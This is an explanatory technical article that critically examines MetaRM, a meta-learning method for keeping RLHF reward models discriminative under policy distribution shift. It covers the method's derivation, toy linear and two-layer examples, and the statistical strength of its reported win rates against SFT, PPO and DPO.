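# MetaRM and the loss of discrimination in reward models during RLHF

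## Why a reward model's scores draw together during training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. The language model then trains to write answers that score higher.

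In 2024 a group at Fudan University reported that a reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt move closer together as training goes on. They took this as a sign that the model was becoming less able to distinguish better answers from worse ones, and they proposed a fix called MetaRM. The observation is hard to interpret, though, because scores can also draw together without the model losing this ability.

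### From human choices to a score

RLHF usually has three steps, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes their standard form. In the first, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example prompts with good answers to produce the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. In the second, they sample two answers to each prompt from the SFT model, ask a person which is better, and train the reward model on these preference pairs. The reward model often starts as a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number.

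The last step is reinforcement learning, which in this literature mostly uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that changes the model in small, bounded steps. The language model being trained, now called the policy, starts as the SFT model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes answers that scored better than expected more likely and the rest less likely.

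The policy does not train on the bare score. Developers subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the SFT model:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{policy}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the answers varied, so that the policy does not collapse onto a single high-scoring answer, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

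The scores get their meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A gap of 1 implies that people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. A gap of 0.1 implies about 52%, which is close to a coin toss. Only gaps count: adding 5 to every score changes nothing. To train the reward model, developers minimise the loss

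$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

averaged over the preference pairs, where w marks the answer the person chose and l the one they rejected. With no gap the loss on a pair is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by 1, and rises to 1.31 if it trails by 1.

These probabilities can be quite accurate in practice. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic checked them in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) by plotting how often the reward model ranked a pair correctly against the size of the gap. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed the formula closely, and those trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. A small gap is therefore a prediction that people will be nearly split on the pair, and it is correct if they are.

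### MetaRM and the observation behind it

MetaRM retrains the reward model on the old human labels while also pushing it to spread its scores on fresh, unlabelled answers from the current policy. The method first appeared as a section of a January 2024 report by Wang and colleagues, a long study of reward modelling that also covers noisy labels and contrastive learning. Dou, Liu and colleagues devoted a separate paper to it, *MetaRM*, in May 2024. They published the conference version, *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, in the proceedings of AAAI, a general AI conference, in April 2025.

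The three publications report the same set of experiments, so they don't count as three separate confirmations. The main table, which compares the policy with the SFT model after each round of training, has identical figures in all three. Some of the description around it did change. Wang and colleagues put the supervised dialogue data at 96,000 conversations, while both later papers put it at 52,000.

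The January report states that the reward model does not "significantly distinguish" between answers from the shifted policy, but does not plot how this changes over training. Dou and colleagues open their May paper with such a plot. They picked 1,000 prompts at random and, at each point in training, sampled two answers to each prompt from the policy, scored both, and took the difference between the scores. The variance of these 1,000 differences fell as PPO went on.

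Variance is a sensible measure of how far apart the scores are. Both answers come from the same policy, so the differences between their scores average zero, and the variance of those differences is the average squared gap between two answers to one prompt. Neither paper's caption gives figures for the start and end of the curve, but the vertical axis in the AAAI version has marks at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If the scores are raw, a variance of 0.6 means a typical gap of about 0.77 and an implied preference of 68% for the higher-scoring answer, while a variance of 0.2 means a gap of about 0.45 and a preference of 61%. A fall from 0.6 to 0.2 would be a real loss of contrast, though 61% is still some way above the 50% that would mean no preference.

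For the AAAI version, Dou and colleagues added two histograms of the score difference between two answers to the same prompt, one for answers from the initial policy and one for answers from the policy after PPO. After PPO, the two answers to most prompts had nearly the same score. From this, they conclude that the reward model "fails to capture subtle differences between responses" once the policy has changed.

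In ordinary RLHF, the reward model's weights stay fixed throughout PPO, so any given answer gets the same score at the end of training as at the start. The scores draw together only because the policy writes different answers as training proceeds, and the dispute is over how these answers differ from the earlier ones.

### Score spread and ranking accuracy

The usual word for this finding, "discrimination", covers two properties. Score spread is how far apart the reward model's scores are for different answers to one prompt, whether or not the order is right. Ranking accuracy is how often the reward model scores the better of two answers higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as agreement with the true reward on the order of a pair, and stresses that the result depends on where the pairs come from. Benchmark accuracy can mislead because benchmarks mostly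 contain answers from other models, while RLHF applies the reward model only to answers from the current policy.

The spread of a reward model's scores can change independently of its ranking accuracy. Dividing every score by ten shrinks the spread tenfold but leaves the accuracy unchanged. Adding large random numbers to the scores increases the spread while lowering the accuracy towards 50%.

The variance curve and the histograms measure only the spread of the scores. Nobody labelled the 1,000 pairs, so it is unknown how often the higher-scoring answer was better, at the start or the end of training. Dou and colleagues do report accuracy, but on held-out pairs from the original preference data rather than on answers from the late policy.

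### Distribution shift as the cause

Dou and colleagues attribute the narrowing of scores to distribution shift, the growing difference between the answers the reward model was trained on and those the policy now writes. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) had already warned in *Llama 2*, Meta's account of training its chat models, that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers from a newer policy. Meta therefore had people label answers from the latest model before each new round of tuning. This works but takes a great deal of labelling, which MetaRM is meant to avoid.

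Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare two ideal reward models, one with the best possible fit to human choices on the SFT model's answers and the other with the best possible fit on the current policy's answers. By definition, the first cannot have a lower loss than the second on the current policy's answers, and the two will typically match only at the first training step. More labels on the SFT model's answers do not close the gap. This theoretical argument safely assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, since a perfect fit would hold everywhere.

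Distribution shift alone gives a reason to expect a reward model to make errors on unfamiliar answers, but not to give them nearly equal scores. Its loss can be high because it scores the answers too close together or because it scores them far apart in the wrong order. Something else must therefore explain the shrinking spread.

### Answers that have become alike

The innocent explanation is that the policy's answers have become more similar to each other. Two nearly identical answers deserve nearly identical scores.

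PPO tends to draw the scores together. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one that scores 2 and one that scores 0, and that people agree with the scores. If the policy picks each answer half the time, the difference in score between two samples has a variance of 2. After training, if it picks the better answer 95% of the time, the variance is 0.38. The variance has fallen by about four fifths because the training worked, and the reward model was right throughout.

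The AAAI version contains evidence of something like this. Dou and colleagues measured the diversity of the answers with an index that adds SelfBLEU, which counts short word sequences that answers share, to a measure of how close the answers are in meaning. Lower values mean more diverse answers. In the table, DPO stands for direct preference optimization, which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

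| Source of the answers | Harmless | Helpful | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answers in the human data | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| SFT model | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| RLHF with MetaRM | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The index rises six- or sevenfold from the SFT model to ordinary PPO on all three tasks. The KL penalty, which is meant partly to preserve variety, did not prevent this at β = 0.05. MetaRM recovers a little of the lost diversity, but its policy is still far closer in diversity to PPO's than to the SFT model. DPO loses about as much diversity, and it has no separate reward model whose failure could be the cause.

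Dou and colleagues present the table as a side result and do not connect it to the variance curve. It should have been a control for the curve, though an imperfect one, because they computed the index over the whole test set, while the curve compares two answers to the same prompt. Stock phrases that recur across different prompts would therefore also raise the index. Bai and colleagues saw this earlier in their project, when many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, for instance by advising the user to seek therapy. Repetition of this kind may well account for some of the 0.47 on the harmlessness task.

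More than one laboratory has observed this loss of variety. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of the policy's answers, a measure of how unpredictable they are, falls continuously during RLHF. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) finds lower diversity after RLHF in most of the settings it covers. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) also see nearly identical scores late in training, and write that this happens "when the responses become more homogeneous".

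Human ratings also suggest that the scores draw together because the answers themselves become harder to tell apart, and they are perhaps the best evidence for this explanation. Meta's raters rated how strongly they preferred one answer to another, on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Touvron and colleagues found that as the policy improved over successive batches, raters put a growing share of pairs in the lowest category. The raters were having trouble telling the answers apart, and their choices did not involve a reward model.

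On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model agreed with the raters on 80.7% of pairs where one answer was significantly better, but on only 54.7% where the difference was negligible. By the Bradley-Terry formula, these accuracies correspond to score gaps of about 1.4 and 0.19, respectively. If late training produces more pairs with negligible differences, a well-calibrated reward model has to give smaller gaps.

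The reward model may still be at fault. Bai and colleagues report its ranking accuracy on human-labelled pairs from three sources: 74% on answers mostly from their early models, 70% on answers picked as the best of several samples, and 67% on answers from policies trained with RLHF. Their reward model had trained on data from all three sources, so unfamiliar text cannot fully explain the drop. They attribute it to better answers being harder to tell apart.

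In a related test that kept only pairs in which both answers scored highly, accuracy fell as the minimum score rose. The paper gives three causes without separating their effects: finer distinctions may require a more capable reward model, the training data contains few very good answers, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. Only the first two would be faults in the reward model.

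The variance of the scores probably shrinks both because the responses become more alike and because the reward model gets worse at telling them apart. The first cause probably matters more than Dou and colleagues allow, since a sixfold rise in the similarity index is too large to leave out of the explanation. The variance curve can't show how much of the shrinkage is due to the reward model.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

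The most direct way to test whether the reward model's near-ties are correct is to have several people label each pair of answers from the late policy. If the raters agree on a winner but the reward model still gives a near-tie, it has failed to detect a difference that people can see. If the raters split evenly, the near-tie was right. Labeling a few hundred pairs from the start of PPO and a few hundred from the end would help a lot, and would also measure how accurately the reward model ranks the policy's own answers.

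Scoring a fixed set of answers throughout a single PPO run would produce a flat line, because the reward model does not change. A fixed set is useful for comparing different reward models. One could take answers from late in training and score them with the original reward model, with one trained on new human labels for late answers, and with a gold reward model, a stronger model that stands in for human judgement in experiments. If the last two give the answers widely spread scores and rank them in the same order, the original failed to detect differences between the answers. Wider scores alone would not be enough to show this, since any reward model can be made to give them.

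An easier check needs no labels. One could match each of the 1,000 late pairs with one of the 1,000 early pairs that has the same overlap in wording and meaning. If the late pairs still have smaller score gaps, similarity as measured does not account for the whole fall. Showing that the gaps ought to be larger would still require a judgement of quality.

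## How MetaRM retrains the reward model

MetaRM trains on the old preference pairs and the meta dataset, which contains prompts with unlabelled answers from the current policy.

### The difference function

Nobody has labelled the policy's new answers, so there is no preference loss to compute on them. In its place Dou and colleagues define a difference function J, which measures score spread. For one prompt x with k answers s₁ to s_k,

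$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r(x,s_i)-r(x,s_j)|\big)$$

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry model. Each pair of answers contributes 0.5 if the scores tie and nearly 1 if they are far apart. With five answers per prompt, the number in the experiments, there are ten pairs and J lies between 0.4 and 0.8. If the five scores are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, J is 0.44. If they are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is 0.68.

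The slope of σ is 0.25 at a gap of zero, 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. A step that raises J therefore pushes hardest on pairs of answers with nearly equal scores. It pushes them apart in their existing order, so if one answer leads another by 0.01, the step increases that lead even if it was noise.

### One step of training

MetaRM changes how each training step on the old preference pairs works. Algorithm 1 in the paper runs as follows, with θ for the reward model's weights and L for the ordinary preference loss:

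1. Draw a batch of labelled preference pairs, and a separate batch of prompts with policy answers from the meta dataset. The prompts in the two batches need not match.
2. Compute J on the policy answers at the current weights θ.
3. Take a temporary step uphill on J, to θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ).
4. Compute L on the labelled pairs at θ′, and take its gradient there.
5. Return to the original weights and apply that gradient to them: θ ← θ − α∇L(θ′).

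The algorithm then discards θ′ and starts again with new batches. J affects the permanent update only by determining the point at which the algorithm takes the gradient of L. With η = 0, the procedure is ordinary reward model training.

MetaRM's update contains no term that explicitly pushes the scores apart, so any widening must come indirectly, through the change in ∇L. A more obvious design would subtract some multiple of J from the loss, which would add such a push to every update. Huang and colleagues later did something similar with an entropy term.

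Dou and colleagues set both α and η to 0.000005, used batches of 16 for both kinds of data, and went through the preference pairs once. If each item in the second batch is a prompt with all five of its answers, as their notation implies, each step scores 80 policy answers in addition to the 32 answers in the labelled pairs. This adds a good deal of computation but still costs much less than hiring people to label data.

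The meta dataset changes each round. In round 1, the SFT model generates five answers to each training prompt. In later rounds, the policy from the previous round generates them, and the retrained reward model is then used in the next run of PPO. To adapt a reward model to a new kind of prompt, Dou and colleagues have the policy answer such prompts and use the answers in the same way. The human labels stay the same throughout.

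### A first-order method

The temporary step comes from meta-learning, the study of how to train a model so that it adapts well later. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the best-known version, MAML. MAML takes a temporary gradient step on a few examples of a task, then measures the loss at the new weights on other examples of that task. It then updates the original weights to reduce that loss.

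Full MAML requires second derivatives because it accounts for how a change in the original weights would alter the temporary step. Finn and colleagues also tested a first-order version, which omits these derivatives and applies the gradient computed at the new weights directly to the original weights. On a standard image task with one example per class, this version reached 48.1% accuracy, against 48.7% for the full method, with considerably less computation. MetaRM's last step has the same first-order form.

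The two methods use the temporary step for different purposes, however. In MAML, it simulates the step the model will take when it adapts to a new task. MetaRM takes the temporary step in the direction that increases J, and only while training the reward model, so the model that scores answers during PPO has the weights θ, not θ′.

If training continued until the updates vanished, the gradient of L would be zero at the temporary weights θ′, so θ′ would be the weights that fit the human labels. The reward model in actual use would be one J-step short of θ′ and have a slightly smaller spread. Taking one more J-step at the end and keeping θ′ would give the wider spread, but Algorithm 1 does not include this.

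### The claim that helpful pairs get more weight

Dou and colleagues describe the effect differently. They argue that MetaRM learns more from the preference pairs that help to widen the spread on the policy's answers, and less from the others. Their derivation, which already stood in the January 2024 report by Wang and colleagues, starts with a Taylor expansion of the loss at the temporary weights:

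$$L(\theta') \approx L(\theta) + \eta\,\nabla L\cdot\nabla J$$

The new term is a dot product, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones. Dou and colleagues reason that if lowering L on some pairs and raising J require similar changes to the weights, the dot product is greater, so the gradient is larger and the reward model learns more from those pairs.

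*Learning to Generalize* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) had already used the same expansion for a method that trains on some kinds of data while checking that each step also helps on others. Its loss contains a dot product that rewards agreement between the two gradients. But its algorithm differentiates through the temporary step, as full MAML does, and both of its losses use labels.

The MetaRM version has the sign reversed. Training lowers L by moving against ∇L. If a pair helps to widen the spread, that step moves along ∇J, so ∇L and ∇J point in opposite directions and their dot product is negative, not positive. The error can be fixed, since training minimises the whole expression and would therefore favour negative products. A larger loss also does not by itself mean a larger gradient, and the gradient determines how much the reward model learns from a pair.

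A more serious difficulty is that the expression above is not what the algorithm descends. Write H_L and H_J for the Hessians of L and J, the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. To first order in η, the gradient that Algorithm 1 applies is

$$\nabla L(\theta') \approx \nabla L + \eta H_L\nabla J$$

whereas differentiating the expanded loss gives

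$$\nabla L + \eta H_L\nabla J + \eta H_J\nabla L$$

The last term is of the same order in η as the one before it. Dou and colleagues start from a correct relation between the two gradients: the applied one equals the other multiplied by (I + ηH_J)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. They then treat this factor as a constant, because it does not depend on which preference pairs are in the batch, and drop it. But the factor is a matrix, so it can change the gradient's direction as well as its length. To first order in η, it exactly cancels the extra term, so it is an error to drop the factor and keep the term.

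Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, found the same difference between MAML and its first-order version, which lacks one of the two Hessian terms. They still showed that the first-order version favours agreement between gradients. Their two losses come from random batches of the same task, so the batches can be swapped without changing the average, and each Hessian term is on average half the gradient of the two gradients' dot product. J and L cannot be swapped this way, because J measures score spread on unlabelled answers while L measures fit to human choices.

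### A linear example

A small example, which is not in any of the MetaRM papers, shows what the applied gradient does. Suppose each answer has two features and its score is their weighted sum, with weights θ = (0.5, 0.2). In preference pair A, the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's are (1, 1), so the chosen answer scores 0.7 higher. In pair B, the difference is (1, −1), so the chosen answer scores 0.3 higher. The policy's two answers to some prompt differ only in the second feature, by e = (0, 1), so their scores differ by the second weight, 0.2.

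Fitting pair A raises the second weight, which widens the gap between the policy's answers, while fitting pair B narrows that gap. By Dou and colleagues' account, MetaRM should therefore make A count more in training and B count less.

In ordinary training, a pair's weight in the gradient is the probability that the reward model assigns to the wrong choice, σ(−gap). This is 0.33 for A and 0.43 for B. The temporary step here uses η = 4, far larger than in practice, to make the effect visible. The prefactor of J is 1/2 for two answers and the slope of σ at 0.2 is about 0.248, so the second component of θ rises by 4 × 0.5 × 0.248 ≈ 0.495, giving θ′ = (0.5, 0.695). With θ′, A's gap grows to 1.195 and its weight in the gradient falls to 0.23. B's gap drops to −0.195, so its chosen answer now scores below the rejected one, and its weight rises to 0.55.

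Both changes are the opposite of what the paper's explanation predicts. After a step of size 0.1 on the summed loss, the gap between the policy's answers is 0.168 with MetaRM and 0.191 with ordinary training.

The temporary step has already improved the fit to pair A, so A needs little further correction. The same step has worsened the fit to pair B, so B produces a large correction in the opposite direction. The algorithm applies this correction to the original weights, where the spread in rewards was never widened, so the update makes that spread narrower than it was at the start.

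With pair A alone, MetaRM still widens the gap less than ordinary training does, to 0.223 rather than 0.233, so pair B does not explain the result. Restoring the missing Hessian term barely helps, giving a gap of 0.170 with both pairs.

The same holds for any linear reward model on any data, as long as the steps are small. The preference loss of a linear model is convex, so its slope in any direction never decreases as the weights move that way. The temporary step along ∇J therefore either increases the component of ∇L along ∇J or leaves it unchanged. Subtracting the resulting gradient from the original weights then leaves the spread no wider than ordinary training would. MetaRM is meant to widen the spread, so it would have been counterproductive if Dou and colleagues had frozen the network and trained only its final layer, which would have made the reward model linear.

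*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm that does weight examples by the agreement of their gradients. It gives every training example its own weight. The algorithm computes how a small increase in that weight would change the loss on a clean validation set, sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. With J in place of the validation measure, this rule would give pair A all the weight in the example and pair B none. Dou and colleagues describe this behaviour, but Algorithm 1 has no step that produces it.

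### What depth can change

The linear argument fails for a real reward model because the model has many layers. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks whose layers are all linear. The output of such a network is a linear function of the input, but the loss is not convex in the weights. A feature's strength is a product of weights from different layers, and the gradient for the weight in one layer is multiplied by the weight in the other. Strengthening a feature therefore makes later updates to it larger.

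This can reverse the result of the example. If each weight is replaced with a product of two equal weights, so that the second feature has strength 0.2 = 0.447 × 0.447, and everything else stays the same, the temporary step raises both factors to 0.669. With pair A alone, A's weight in the gradient still falls, from 0.33 to 0.28, but the multiplier grows by half, so the feature gets a larger update than in ordinary training. The table gives the gap between the policy's two answers after one step, starting from 0.2.

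| Reward model | Preference pairs | Ordinary training | MetaRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | A and B | 0.191 | 0.168 |
| One layer | A only | 0.233 | 0.223 |
| Two layers | A and B | 0.196 | 0.188 |
| Two layers | A only | 0.213 | 0.217 |

MetaRM widens the spread more than ordinary training does only in the last row, where the labels favour the feature on which the policy's answers differ. With both pairs, the labels on balance oppose that feature, and the amplification removes it faster. The update from A grows by 26% and the update from B by 71%, so even here MetaRM does not selectively weight the helpful pair.

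This suggests a better argument for MetaRM than the one in the paper. The temporary step may strengthen the features that separate the policy's current answers, so that the reward model learns more from the old labels about whether those features should raise or lower the reward. The toy network doesn't show whether this happens in a network with seven billion weights and nonlinear layers. Even in the toy network, it happens only if the feature starts out weak, because once the feature is strong enough, the fall in A's weight outweighs the larger multiplier.

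Network depth can also greatly change the behaviour of a related algorithm, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which takes a temporary step uphill on the training loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Moon, Si and Yun (2026) proved in *Minor First, Major Last* that in a linear classifier, SAM's weights end up pointing in the same direction as those from ordinary gradient descent. With a second layer, the directions can differ, even with a single training example. In one variant of SAM, feature weights that start smaller than the temporary step shrink toward zero while larger ones grow, so the network can come to rely on the less informative feature. The theorems do not carry over to MetaRM, because its temporary step climbs J rather than the training loss L, but it is very likely still true that one cannot infer a deep network's behaviour from the linear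 case.

The size of the temporary step also matters. In Algorithm 1, it is a plain gradient step, which may be too small to change much with η = 0.000005. An optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, would move most of the seven billion weights by roughly η, a much larger step overall. Win rates hardly changed when Dou and colleagues varied η tenfold, which could mean that the method is robust or that the temporary step has very little effect.

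MetaRM's effect on the spread of scores therefore has to be measured. Dou and colleagues report wider score differences after retraining, but their derivation does not explain why.

### Where the preference information comes from

J does not measure whether the better answers get the higher scores. Five answers with scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a J of 0.68, and reversing the scores leaves J unchanged. Dou and colleagues take a high J as a sign that the reward model can detect subtle differences between answers, but a reward model that scored the worse answer in every pair much higher would also have a high J.

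The reward model can learn which of two answers is better only from the old labels. Suppose people preferred the longer answer in most of the old pairs because the early answers were too short, but the late policy writes answers that are too long. A reward model that learned to favour length would score the longer of two late answers higher, although people would now prefer the shorter one. A temporary step on J would widen that gap just as it would widen a correct one, and the old pairs may not contain any answers long enough to correct the error.

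The old labels are also noisy. Wang and colleagues cite an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. They also trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data, which MetaRM uses too. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the ten models' average score was higher for the response that the human labeler had rejected.

Ren and colleagues argue that correcting a bias in training data requires a small, clean set of labelled examples that match the conditions in which the model will be used, because without one the problem is "inherently ill-defined". MetaRM's meta dataset matches those conditions, since the current policy wrote the answers, but it has no labels.

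## What the experiments found over successive rounds

Dou and colleagues repeated the cycle of reward model training and PPO up to five times, and after each round compared the policy's answers with those of the SFT model. The policy won more often over the first three or four rounds. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from MetaRM, because they report no comparison run with an ordinary reward model over the same number of rounds.

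### Models, data and judges

Every experiment used the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a small model from 2023. GPT-4, released the same year, was one of the judges. For dialogue, the reward model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has about 161,000 comparisons of answers for helpfulness or harmlessness. For summarisation, it trained on Reddit TL;DR, which pairs each post with two summaries, one of them marked as better.

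Each comparison used 100 randomly chosen test prompts. To test harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used red-teaming prompts, which people had written to provoke harmful answers. Human raters picked the better answer or declared a tie, without knowing which model had written which answer. GPT-4 judged the same comparisons, with the two answers in random order.

Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 91% of the time and that the raters agreed with each other 93% of the time. Both figures are high for preference judgements; the same report cites 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's labellers. In the comparison with DPO on summaries, MetaRM lost 35 times by GPT-4's judgements and 20 times by the humans'. If both judged the same 100 pairs, they differed on at least 15, so the 91% agreement can't hold for every comparison.

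The instructions to GPT-4 are a bigger problem. The dialogue prompt in the appendix to Dou and colleagues' May 2024 paper covers "the potential harm" of two answers but not which is more helpful. The one in the January report covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. Since both papers report the same win rates, one of the appendices presumably has the wrong prompt.

Both papers print the same prompt for GPT-4's comparison of summaries, and its criterion is harm. Few summaries of Reddit posts are harmful, and a harmless summary can still miss the point of the post. GPT-4 may have judged general quality anyway, since the prompt ends with the question of which summary is better. It declared ties on only 5 to 15 of the 100 prompts in each round, and a judge looking only for harm would probably have declared far more. The human ratings are still the safer evidence on summaries, because the raters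 had to consider quality and usefulness as well as harm.

### Win rates against the SFT model

The table gives the number of prompts out of 100 on which GPT-4 preferred the MetaRM policy to the SFT model, with the human raters' figure in parentheses.

| Round | Harmless | Helpful | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 (48) | 39 (44) | 51 (54) |
| 2 | 65 (63) | 62 (65) | 55 (57) |
| 3 | 69 (72) | 73 (69) | 67 (63) |
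| 4 | 64 (68) | 67 (65) | 78 (77) |
| 5 | not run | not run | 72 (69) |

A policy with a 44% win rate can still beat the SFT model more often than it loses, because many comparisons end in ties. In round 1, GPT-4 declared 44 ties and only 12 losses on harmlessness, and 52 ties and 9 losses on helpfulness. Most of the later gain on dialogue came from ties turning into wins. On summaries, the gain came mainly from a drop in losses, from 38 in round 1 to 17 in round 4.

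With 100 prompts, the standard error of a win rate (the typical size of its sampling error) is between 4 and 5 points, and that of the difference between two rounds is 6 or 7 points. The gains from round 1 to the best round are 25, 34 and 27 points, which are far too large to be sampling error, so the policy did improve over the rounds.

After the best round, the win rate fell by 5 points on harmlessness and 6 on each of the other tasks, about one standard error in each case. Dou and colleagues read this as an upper limit to the method, but it is safer to say that the gains levelled off. Every series in the table ends with its first fall. If the researchers stopped each series when the win rate dropped, it would end that way even if the policy had merely stopped improving. The human ratings fell too, though they carry the same sampling error if the raters saw the same answers.

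*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question, which is a sharper test than comparing their totals. Dou and colleagues publish only totals, but if they used the same 100 prompts in every round, they could have counted how many prompts went from a win to a loss between rounds 3 and 4, and how many went the other way.

The usual formula for error bars also works badly when one outcome is rare. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that it tends to understate uncertainty on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For MetaRM's 3 losses on harmlessness in round 3, the formula gives a 95% interval for the loss rate from slightly below zero, which is impossible, to about 6%. An exact calculation gives 0.6% to 8.5%. The 5 losses in round 4 are therefore no sign of decline.

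### The best round against PPO and DPO

Dou and colleagues then compared MetaRM's best round (the third for dialogue and the fourth for summaries) with ordinary PPO and with DPO. The cells show MetaRM's wins, ties and losses.

| Task and opponent | GPT-4 | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, PPO | 54 / 31 / 15 | 58 / 24 / 18 |
| Harmless, DPO | 49 / 16 / 35 | 53 / 14 / 33 |
| Helpful, PPO | 65 / 30 / 5 | 67 / 28 / 5 |
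| Helpful, DPO | 58 / 35 / 7 | 56 / 34 / 10 |
| Summary, PPO | 62 / 7 / 31 | 54 / 19 / 27 |
| Summary, DPO | 59 / 6 / 35 | 66 / 14 / 20 |

MetaRM leads in every row, and its leads on helpfulness are very large. Dou and colleagues write that it "significantly outperforms" all the baselines, but they report no significance tests. Its lead is weakest against DPO on harmlessness, where GPT-4 picked a winner on 84 prompts and favored MetaRM 49 to 35. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 16% of the time, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The human raters' split of 53 to 33 would occur about 4% of the time, which is only weak evidence that MetaRM is better.

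The choice of round also favours MetaRM. Dou and colleagues chose the round with the highest win rate against the SFT model, then reported that win rate as the method's result. When two rounds are equally good, reporting the higher of their noisy win rates inflates the result by 2 or 3 points on average. This is too small to explain MetaRM's large leads over PPO. Using new prompts for the final comparison would have removed the bias.

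### Prompts from other sources

Dou and colleagues tested whether MetaRM also adapts a reward model to new kinds of prompt, using helpfulness prompts from Oasst1, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, and harmlessness prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Against the SFT model, MetaRM won 48, tied 41 and lost 11 on helpfulness, and won 52, tied 35 and lost 13 on harmlessness. Against PPO, it won 39, tied 43 and lost 18 on helpfulness, and won 40, tied 34 and lost 26 on harmlessness.

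The helpfulness result against PPO is fairly convincing, but the harmlessness result is not. If the harmlessness test also used 100 prompts, two equally good methods would produce a split at least as uneven as 40 to 26 about 11% of the time.

Wang and colleagues call the drop from the familiar prompts "slight", but it is 17 points on harmlessness and 25 on helpfulness when measured against the best round on those prompts. Round 1 may be a fairer comparison if this test involved only one round of adaptation, and the new figures are a little higher than that round's 44 and 39 on familiar prompts. Either way, PPO's reward model was also trained on the old labels, so the test shows that a policy trained with MetaRM did at least as well as ordinary PPO on unfamiliar prompts.

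### Changes in the reward model

MetaRM is supposed to work by changing the reward model, but win rates measure the policy. The direct evidence that the reward model changes is a histogram of the absolute score differences between answers to the same prompt, for 1,000 random prompts. With the ordinary reward model, most differences lie between 0 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With MetaRM, the differences are more spread out and the peak is lower.

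Dou and colleagues normalised the differences to the range from 0 to 1 without explaining how. If they divided each model's differences by that model's own largest one, a single extreme pair could produce the pattern. For example, if the ordinary reward model gave differences below 1 on 999 prompts and a difference of 5 on the last, normalisation would squeeze the 999 into the range from 0 to 0.2. If both models shared one scale, the histogram does show a wider spread. Reporting the raw scores would have shown whether the spread was actually wider.

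A wider spread would be harmful if it made the rankings less accurate, so Dou and colleagues tracked accuracy on held-out pairs from the original preference data during reward model training. The curves for MetaRM's first three rounds stay close to the curve for ordinary training. The researchers conclude that MetaRM preserves what the reward model learned from people. The results support that conclusion for the original answers, but not for the late policy's answers.

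The sensitivity test set η, the size of the temporary step on the difference function, to 0.000001, 0.000005 and 0.00001. GPT-4's win rates, averaged over the three settings, were within 1 point of those in the main setting in all nine comparisons, and the human raters' averages were within 2 points.

Dou and colleagues take this as evidence of stability, but the agreement is surprisingly close. When the main setting is removed from the averages, the average of the other two is always within 1.5 points of the main setting's result as judged by GPT-4, and within 3 points as judged by humans. If each setting's policy had been tested on a separate set of 100 prompts, sampling error alone would typically have produced a gap of around 5 points. Reusing the same prompts would shrink the gap, but the three policies probably also did about equally well on most individual prompts.

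The temporary step may hardly affect training, which would also explain why accuracy on the old pairs did not change. The test did not include a run with η = 0, which would have shown whether the step matters.

### Reward and perplexity during PPO

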